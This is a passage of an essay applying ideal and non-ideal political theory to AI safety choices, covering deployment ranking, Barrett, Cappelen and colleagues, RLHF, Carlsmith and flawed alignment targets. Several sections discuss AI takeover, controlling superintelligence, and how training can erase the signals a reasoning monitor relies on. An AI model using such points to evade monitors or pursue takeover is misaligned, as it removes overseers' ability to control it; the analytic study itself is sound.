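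This is a serious position, and parts of it rest on ordinary assumptions. The reward function experiments and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot showed that a small mistake in an objective can lead to a terrible result under strong optimisation. But the tie requires near-certainty about every plan, and most of the reply concerns what happens when that certainty is even slightly incomplete.

A plan with a 95% chance of extinction leaves humanity five times as likely to survive as a plan with a 99% chance. Yudkowsky suggested in a 2022 essay that people who expect to fail should still try to improve humanity's log odds of survival. On that scale, going from a 1% to a 5% chance of survival is as big an improvement as going from about 16% to 50%.

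Two courses can also differ in how soon disaster is likely to come. If one carries a 10% chance of disaster each year and another carries 5%, the chance of getting through ten years is about 35% on the first and 60% on the second. Even if both were certain to end in disaster, people would live longer on the second and have more time to agree on a ban or find a better method.

The book's argument is about superintelligence, so it doesn't imply that a medicine chatbot and a hacking model are equally dangerous. But it is a reason for assessors to look again at deployments that speed up AI research, particularly inside AI companies, because part of their risk is that they bring superintelligence closer.

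Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and still say that none of the plans is tolerable. They could add that nobody can measure the difference between 95% and 99%. That is true, but it makes two very different plans incomparable, not equal. A plan with a working safeguard can still rank above the same plan without it, even if neither can be ranked against a third. If someone is going to build the system regardless, that safeguard may be worth having. The risk of such rankings is that the builder will present a plan's top rank as permission to build it.

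Whether "not building" is a feasible option depends on who is choosing. A company can stop its own work but not its rivals', while a group of governments might be able to stop everyone. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than do so in a way that gives up human control (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, beginning with a threshold based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They cited the competitive disadvantage from OpenAI's own September pause as a reason for shared rules. OpenAI expects such limits to loosen as safeguards improve, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone now knows how to build a safeguard that would justify loosening them.

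## Setting a direction for repeated choices and for safety research

An AI company has to choose among deployments every few months, and each choice affects which options it will have next time. It could take the safest option every time and still end up in a more dangerous position than it needed to. Some philosophers think this is why people need an ideal. Even if an ideal is useless for comparing two options, it might still be a good long-term target.

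### The nearest hill and the highest peak

A. John Simmons argued for a long-term target in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), and Gerald Gaus examined the argument in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). They compare reform to climbing in a mountain range, where height stands for justice. A walker who always heads uphill may only reach the top of a foothill, because the route to the highest peak may start by going down.

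An AI company can also get stuck with a design that is less safe than one it could have reached. Suppose its customer-service agent makes 100 harmful mistakes a year. Each quarter, the company can add a filter that cuts the yearly number by 10, but after four filters, more filters would catch nothing new. Alternatively, the company could rebuild the agent so that the agent never handles customers' money. The rebuild takes six months, during which mistakes run at 120 a year, and afterwards they fall to 20. A company that always takes the safest next step will add the four filters and stay at 60 mistakes a year.

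The company can avoid this by comparing whole plans instead of single steps, without knowing what a perfect agent would be like. Over three years, the filters lead to 195 mistakes and the rebuild to 110, so the rebuild is the safer plan. The mountain argument is therefore a reason to plan ahead, but not a reason to plan all the way to the ideal.

### Why aiming at the ideal is hard

Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, explains why foothills are common. Two changes that are each good alone can be bad together, which he calls combinatorial complexity. A country might become more just through either generous welfare or open borders, but be unable to afford the welfare if it adopts both. One change can also make a later one harder, which he calls transitional complexity. Opening the borders first might turn voters against welfare. A reform can also create an interest group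 that blocks further reform, or provoke a backlash, as the prohibition of alcohol did.

Both kinds of complexity probably affect AI safety. A company might monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions and also train the model not to write them down. Either measure could help alone, but the training could remove the signs that the monitoring relies on. Another company might let its agent send emails for customers, then discover a year later that it can't easily withdraw the permission because customers have organised their work around it.

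Barrett therefore agrees with Simmons that fixing the worst current problem isn't enough, but he has two objections to aiming at an ideal instead.

Barrett's epistemic objection is that people don't know enough to use an ideal as a target, which has to be more concrete than a benchmark. Three followers of Rawls might accept the same principles but disagree about whether a free market, a welfare state or socialism would put them into practice, and so about whether nationalising healthcare is a step forward. A reformer has to know which institutions would be ideal, whether anyone could bring them about, and which steps lead there. If she is 50% confident of each answer, assuming the earlier ones are right, she is only 12.5% confident of the whole route. Barrett also cites research in which even the most talented forecasters do little better than chance when predicting much more than ten years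 ahead.

The moving-target objection is that the ideal may change while people are working toward it. People learn more about justice, and new technology changes which institutions would serve it best. Karl Popper had warned earlier that if people change course halfway, the steps they have already taken may lead away from the new goal, and that this could happen again. Goals can change quickly in AI, as when ARIA turned away from its plan for verified gatekeepers within two years.

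Some defenders of ideals reply that a target can be provisional, a best guess that people revise. Barrett answers that expecting to revise a target is a reason not to sacrifice much for it. This seems right, but the argument is stronger against some sacrifices than others. The company that rebuilds its agent accepts more mistakes for six months and has made up for them by the end of the first year. A company that accepted more mistakes now because of what it expects AI to be like in 2045 would be taking a much worse gamble. Gaus's "tyranny" is this kind of trade, in which people accept a less just society to pursue an ideal that may be mistaken. Barrett would let progress towards the ideal settle a near-tie, but not much more.

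### Steps that make later steps better

Barrett instead favours changes that make institutions "better at getting better". On this view, people should judge a reform by how much good it would do, how much they would learn from it and how easily they could undo it. For example, a legislature can give a law an expiry date, or let different regions try different policies. A country that experiments this way will never be perfectly just, because some regions will try bad policies, but it may improve faster than one that settles on a single plan.

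This can change which deployment a company should try first. Suppose the company can run a medical chatbot in one of two ways for five years. The established way harms 4 patients a year. The new way is equally likely to harm 1 a year or 9, and the company would find out which within a year. Over a single year, the established way is safer because the new one harms 5 on average. Over five years, the established way harms 20. Starting with the new way and switching back if it proves worse would harm 15 on average (5 in the first year and 10 over the next four). If the company couldn't switch back, the average would be 25.

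So a riskier first step can be part of a safer plan, but only if the company can reverse that step. The company would also have to justify to the first year's patients the extra risk they bear for the benefit of later ones. No such plan is acceptable if the first year could end in a catastrophe.

Barrett adds that knowledge and flexibility can serve bad ends. A company that can tighten its safeguards overnight can relax them just as quickly, perhaps because a rival has relaxed its own. He wants institutions to make successful reforms hard to undo and failed ones easy to change. For an AI company, that could mean letting any engineer add a safeguard but requiring the board's approval to remove one.

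### Could safety measures make things worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that AI safety measures may only delay a failure and make it worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety device, but it would only help her fall from higher up, so it would be irresponsible to give it to her.

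The argument has four premises:

1. Certain failure: a safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. Getting worse: if you expect AI to have more power at its first failure, you should also expect a worse outcome overall.
3. Comparison: you should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people take safety measures than if they don't.
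4. Common decency: you shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse.

In the simplest version, everyone is also certain that a higher fall is worse and that chalk leads to a higher fall. The non-deterministic version requires certainty only about the failure itself. There may be pillows and spikes on the ground, so a particular high fall may do little damage, but the chalk is still a bad idea as long as higher falls are worse on average.

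Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion. They challenge people who work on safety to say which premise is false. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

Optimists reject the first premise, since safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Whether failure is certain depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the chance of failure stays at 1% a year, failure is certain in the long run. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that no failure ever happens is about 81%. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the risk will fall fast enough:

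- Bottlenecking: every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can be.
- The perfection barrier: preventing every disaster takes very precise control, but causing one doesn't.
- Equilibrium fluctuation: even if AI's usefulness for safety grows as fast as its capacity for harm, the balance between them will vary, and one bad moment could be enough.

These are good reasons to expect some risk to remain, but they don't make failure certain. Two of the three philosophers have since examined how humanity might survive. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse four possibilities. In two of them, something stops AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.

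Another reply rejects the second premise because people can limit the damage from a failure, much as a net would protect the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same three problems affect attempts to limit damage. They add that these attempts could also make the timing of failures more variable, which raises the average damage if damage grows steeply with power. Suppose damage is the square of an AI's power level. A failure at level 5 does 25 units of damage, but one that is equally likely at level 1 or level 9 does 41 on average. They accept that some measures avoid this problem, such as handles fixed to the rock, which would make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down.

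A third group of replies concerns more than the first failure. People might learn from that failure, or AI's benefits might outweigh it. Or the worst disaster may be unavoidable, in which case people could still prevent smaller ones before it. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this last reply with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will be fifteen times as deadly, but you should obviously still save the village.

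They answer that the AI case is less clear, since nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen regardless. That is fair, but the example still shows that the argument depends on whether an early failure would make people stop. Suppose AI could fail at four levels of power, causing 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million deaths respectively. It fails at every level it reaches unless it has a safeguard, which prevents every failure except the last.

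| | People stop for good after the first failure | People carry on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 10,000 deaths | 11.11 million deaths |
| With the safeguard | 10 million deaths | 10 million deaths |

The safeguard is a terrible mistake if an early failure would make people stop, but it saves over a million lives if they would carry on. In the latter case, the second premise is false, because the better outcome is the one in which AI first fails at a higher level. With these numbers, the safeguard does more harm than good if there is more than a 10% chance that an early failure would stop people. If the safeguard also had a 50% chance of working at the last level, that threshold would rise to 55%.

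This is a problem for Cappelen and colleagues. They think it somewhat naive to expect a severe failure to end all climbing when a mild one wouldn't. But if a severe failure might not end it, a mild one probably wouldn't, and the right-hand column applies. A climber who falls also has to start again from the ground, whereas an AI company still has its model after an accident.

The argument also doesn't apply to every safety measure. A reader commenting on an online copy of *AI Safety* points out that the argument overlooks pausing or halting development, the measure Yudkowsky mainly argues for. A pause would limit how powerful AI becomes, and so how much damage a failure could do. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some kinds of research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view.

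A more modest version of the argument is useful for ranking. Some safeguards reduce harm from a deployment that would have happened anyway, while others allow a deployment that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If a company would release a powerful model to the public only with good filters, an assessor measuring how the filters affect risk should compare the filtered release with no release. Comparing it with an unfiltered release makes the filters look better than they are.

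### Training on comparisons

AI companies already improve their models step by step without describing a perfect one. Pattison (2025) argues in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* that this is non-ideal theory in practice. In the version published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, Pattison calls alignment rare, high-stakes evidence against the priority of ideal theory.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person or another AI picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a "reward model", which gives every answer a score, and then train the original model to write answers that score highly. In the usual method, they fit the scores r(A) and r(B) so that

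P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

For example, if graders prefer A to B 73% of the time, A's score should be about 1 higher than B's. These scores can be set without anyone describing a perfect answer.

Pattison finds the same approach elsewhere in the industry. Developers patch faults as users discover them and write policies that mostly list what a model must not do, and they expect to revise both the patches and the policies. He contrasts this with older work on fair algorithms, where researchers often removed race or sex from the data because neither would matter in a fair world. The algorithms discriminated anyway, since details such as a postcode can reveal a person's race.

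Pattison argues that graders don't need an ideal in mind when they choose, because they only have to recognise which answer is less harmful. Much of the training material comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke the worst answers they can, so the reward model may learn which answers to avoid without learning what an ideal answer would be.

He seems right that graders don't need an ideal, but they do need a standard. A grader choosing between a blunt, accurate answer and a kind, vague one must decide how much honesty and kindness matter. Companies often give graders written guidance on such questions, and Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method uses a written list of principles. These standards serve the same purpose as the list of weighted values that Wiens's theorist could use to compare societies directly. RLHF is therefore a good example of comparing options without an ideal,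 but the comparison still depends on principles.

RLHF also compares individual answers rather than deployments. If a chatbot advises one worried customer to move her savings to another bank, a grader may reasonably prefer that answer to a vaguer one. But the same advice given to ten million people on the same morning could cause a bank run, and a grader who sees one answer at a time cannot detect this harm. The graders' choices also don't show who will use the model, what it will have permission to do or whether anyone will be monitoring it. A company could therefore use RLHF to improve every answer and still choose the more dangerous deployment.

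The example is fairly weak evidence about ideals. It shows that people can make progress against obvious harms without describing an ideal, but Rawls never denied that they could recognise obvious injustices. Nobody has trained a comparable model from a complete theory of justice, so there is nothing to compare the results with. Since RLHF improves a model through many small comparisons, it could lead to a local optimum rather than the best possible model. A fall in hate speech also doesn't show what the same method will produce when models are much more capable. Pattison himself thinks ideals may help with long-term planning, with duties to do good as well as avoid harm, and with alignment across cultures.

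Other critics doubt that AI systems should learn from preferences at all. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, distinguishes people's preferences from their instructions, interests and values. A smoker may prefer a cigarette even though it isn't in his interest. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and Franklin (2024) propose aligning AI systems with normative standards that promote mutual benefit and limit harm. They expect different systems to serve different ends, because people's values differ. Such standards needn't describe a perfect AI, so one can accept this criticism of RLHF and still reject the priority of ideals.

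### Carlsmith's lower target

Researchers also need to decide what to work on. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the usual goal is too ambitious. Many people imagine that solving alignment means building an AI to which they would happily give unlimited power. Carlsmith finds this standard unclear and unnecessarily demanding, and proposes three others:

- People avoid the problem if AI doesn't take over because nobody builds superintelligent agents.
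- They handle it if somebody does build such agents and AI still doesn't take over.
- They solve it if they handle it, get the main benefits of superintelligence, and can get a significant part of those benefits from the agents themselves.

If people built a superintelligence but kept it locked in a box and never used it, they would have handled the problem but not solved it. They could solve it with an AI that doesn't share human values, provided they could control it and get it to do useful work. By this definition, humanity is currently avoiding the problem, which works only as long as nobody builds superintelligent agents.

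A researcher who followed Carlsmith would first look for ways to get the benefits of AI without relying on its good motives. Large numbers of fast AIs that are only somewhat smarter than people might be enough. She would also study whether anything other than another superintelligence can keep a superintelligence in check. If nothing else can, she would have to work on controlling what AIs want, which Carlsmith considers the central difficulty. For him, letting an AI take over and hoping it behaves well is a last resort.

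His definitions make it easier to see what a proposal would achieve, but they don't determine whether it is better to avoid the problem or try to solve it. People may lose cures for diseases if they avoid it, but may lose everything if they try to solve it. The choice still depends on probabilities and on how much people value the benefits.

### Worley's ranking of approaches

Gordon Worley ranks broad approaches to alignment by their risk of a "false positive", in which people expect an approach to work, try it, and get a result no better than if they hadn't. In a false negative, they pass over an approach that would have worked. Worley thinks the harm from failure could be far greater than the benefit from success, so he prefers the approach with the lower risk of a false positive, other things being equal.

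He compares three approaches. In ambitious value learning, an AI learns what people care about by observing them. In iterated distillation and amplification, people work with an AI, developers train a new AI to match what the team can do, and the cycle repeats. In normative embedded agency, developers build the AI around rules for making decisions that serve humanity's interests.

Worley ranks value learning as the safest. He argues that the second approach also requires an AI to learn what people care about, and adds the danger that the AI will pick up other aims as the cycle repeats. He ranks the third approach last because it has to be right from the start, whereas the second lets people stop and check between cycles.

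This method is attractive because it needs no exact probabilities. If approach B can fail in every way that approach A can, and in other ways too, B is riskier as long as the shared failures are at least as likely under B. Suppose value learning fails 20% of the time when an AI does it in one go. Checking between cycles might reduce that to 5% but add an independent 10% chance of picking up the wrong aims. The second approach would then fail 14.5% of the time and be safer than the first. Worley counts the checks in favour of the second approach when he compares it with the third, but not when he compares it with the first.

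He admits that he is comparing simplified versions and mainly wants to demonstrate the method. The next step would be to apply it to detailed proposals, listing the ways each could appear to work and then fail, and looking for pairs where one proposal has all of the other's weaknesses and more.

### Ruling out bad targets

Other researchers examine the goals that people might give a very powerful AI and ask what would happen if engineers implemented a goal perfectly. The online post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* does this for several ways of combining what billions of people want.

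One idea is to have the AI choose the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. But if 51% of people agreed about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer, the AI would hurt the 49% as much as it could. In ordinary politics, such a majority would hold back because persecution could lead to civil war, but a powerful enough AI would remove that risk.

Another idea is to give each person a utility function, rescale the functions to have the same variance, and maximise their sum. This gives enormous power to anyone who cares about only one outcome. Suppose there are N possible outcomes and Bob values one at 1 and the rest at 0. His standard deviation is about 1/√N, so after rescaling to a variance of 1, he values his favourite about √N more than any other outcome. If everyone else values half the outcomes at 1 and half at 0, the gap between good and bad outcomes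 after rescaling is only 2 for each of them. With a million outcomes, Bob can outvote nearly 500 people who consider his favourite bad. With 10²¹ outcomes, he can outvote about 16 billion, which is more than everyone alive.

The latest published version of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition has a similar flaw, because it gives crueller people more power. A delegate bargains on behalf of each person, on the assumption that a lottery will settle any vote. Suppose that one of 1,000 people, Bill, wants everyone else to suffer. If he would do each of them 1 million units of harm, his one in 1,000 chance of winning gives each an expected harm of 1,000 units, and each would concede almost that much to Bill to prevent it. If he wanted to do only 1,000 units of harm to each, they would each concede at most 1 unit.

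Allowing only Pareto improvements wouldn't fix this. Two countries can find a change that makes neither worse off, but with billions of people, anything an AI could do, including nothing, would make somebody worse off. According to the post, the other flaws share a cause, which is that an AI serving a group doesn't give each person meaningful influence over what it wants for her in particular.

The post points out that researchers can reduce risk in this way without finding a good target. This is true if developers would otherwise have used the bad target and now either replace it with something better or don't build the AI. If developers replace Bill's lottery with the head-to-head vote, they only change who can hurt whom. The method also doesn't reduce the risk from an AI that fails to follow its target. A researcher using this method would assume that each new proposal succeeds, then ask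 who would gain the most influence and what that person could do to everyone else.

### The case for ideal governance research

Some researchers do want to describe an ideal. In a 2018 research agenda, Allan Dafoe identified "AI ideal governance" as a field that studies what institutions and norms for AI should eventually look like. A researcher in this field might ask what a laboratory that really cared about safety would write into its constitution, instead of starting from existing laboratories.

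Supporters argue that such work can affect decisions now. In 2021 the World Economic Forum published six possible economic futures with AI. In one kind, AI does the dull work and people keep the fulfilling jobs. In another, AI does all the work and people enjoy their leisure. Someone who prefers the first might fund AI that works alongside people, while someone who prefers the second might work on a universal basic income.

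Critics worry that one ideal can't suit everybody, and that people may do terrible things for the sake of a perfect future. Supporters reply that an ideal can leave people free to live as they like, and that nobody has to treat it as a fixed plan. The harder objection is that nobody knows how AI will develop. A person from a thousand years ago could hardly have designed good institutions for a modern democracy, and AI could change society at least as much in far less time.

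Barrett's objections apply fully to anyone who would accept more danger today to bring such a future closer, but much less to using an ideal as a source of ideas. A company can rank only the options somebody has thought of, and Barrett accepts that imagining a perfect society sometimes suggests new ones. A researcher who studies ideal governance would next need to work backwards from the imagined institution to something people could try soon. For example, if she concludes that citizens chosen by lot should approve an ideal laboratory's riskiest releases, a real company could try such a panel on one release next year and compare the results with those of its usual process.
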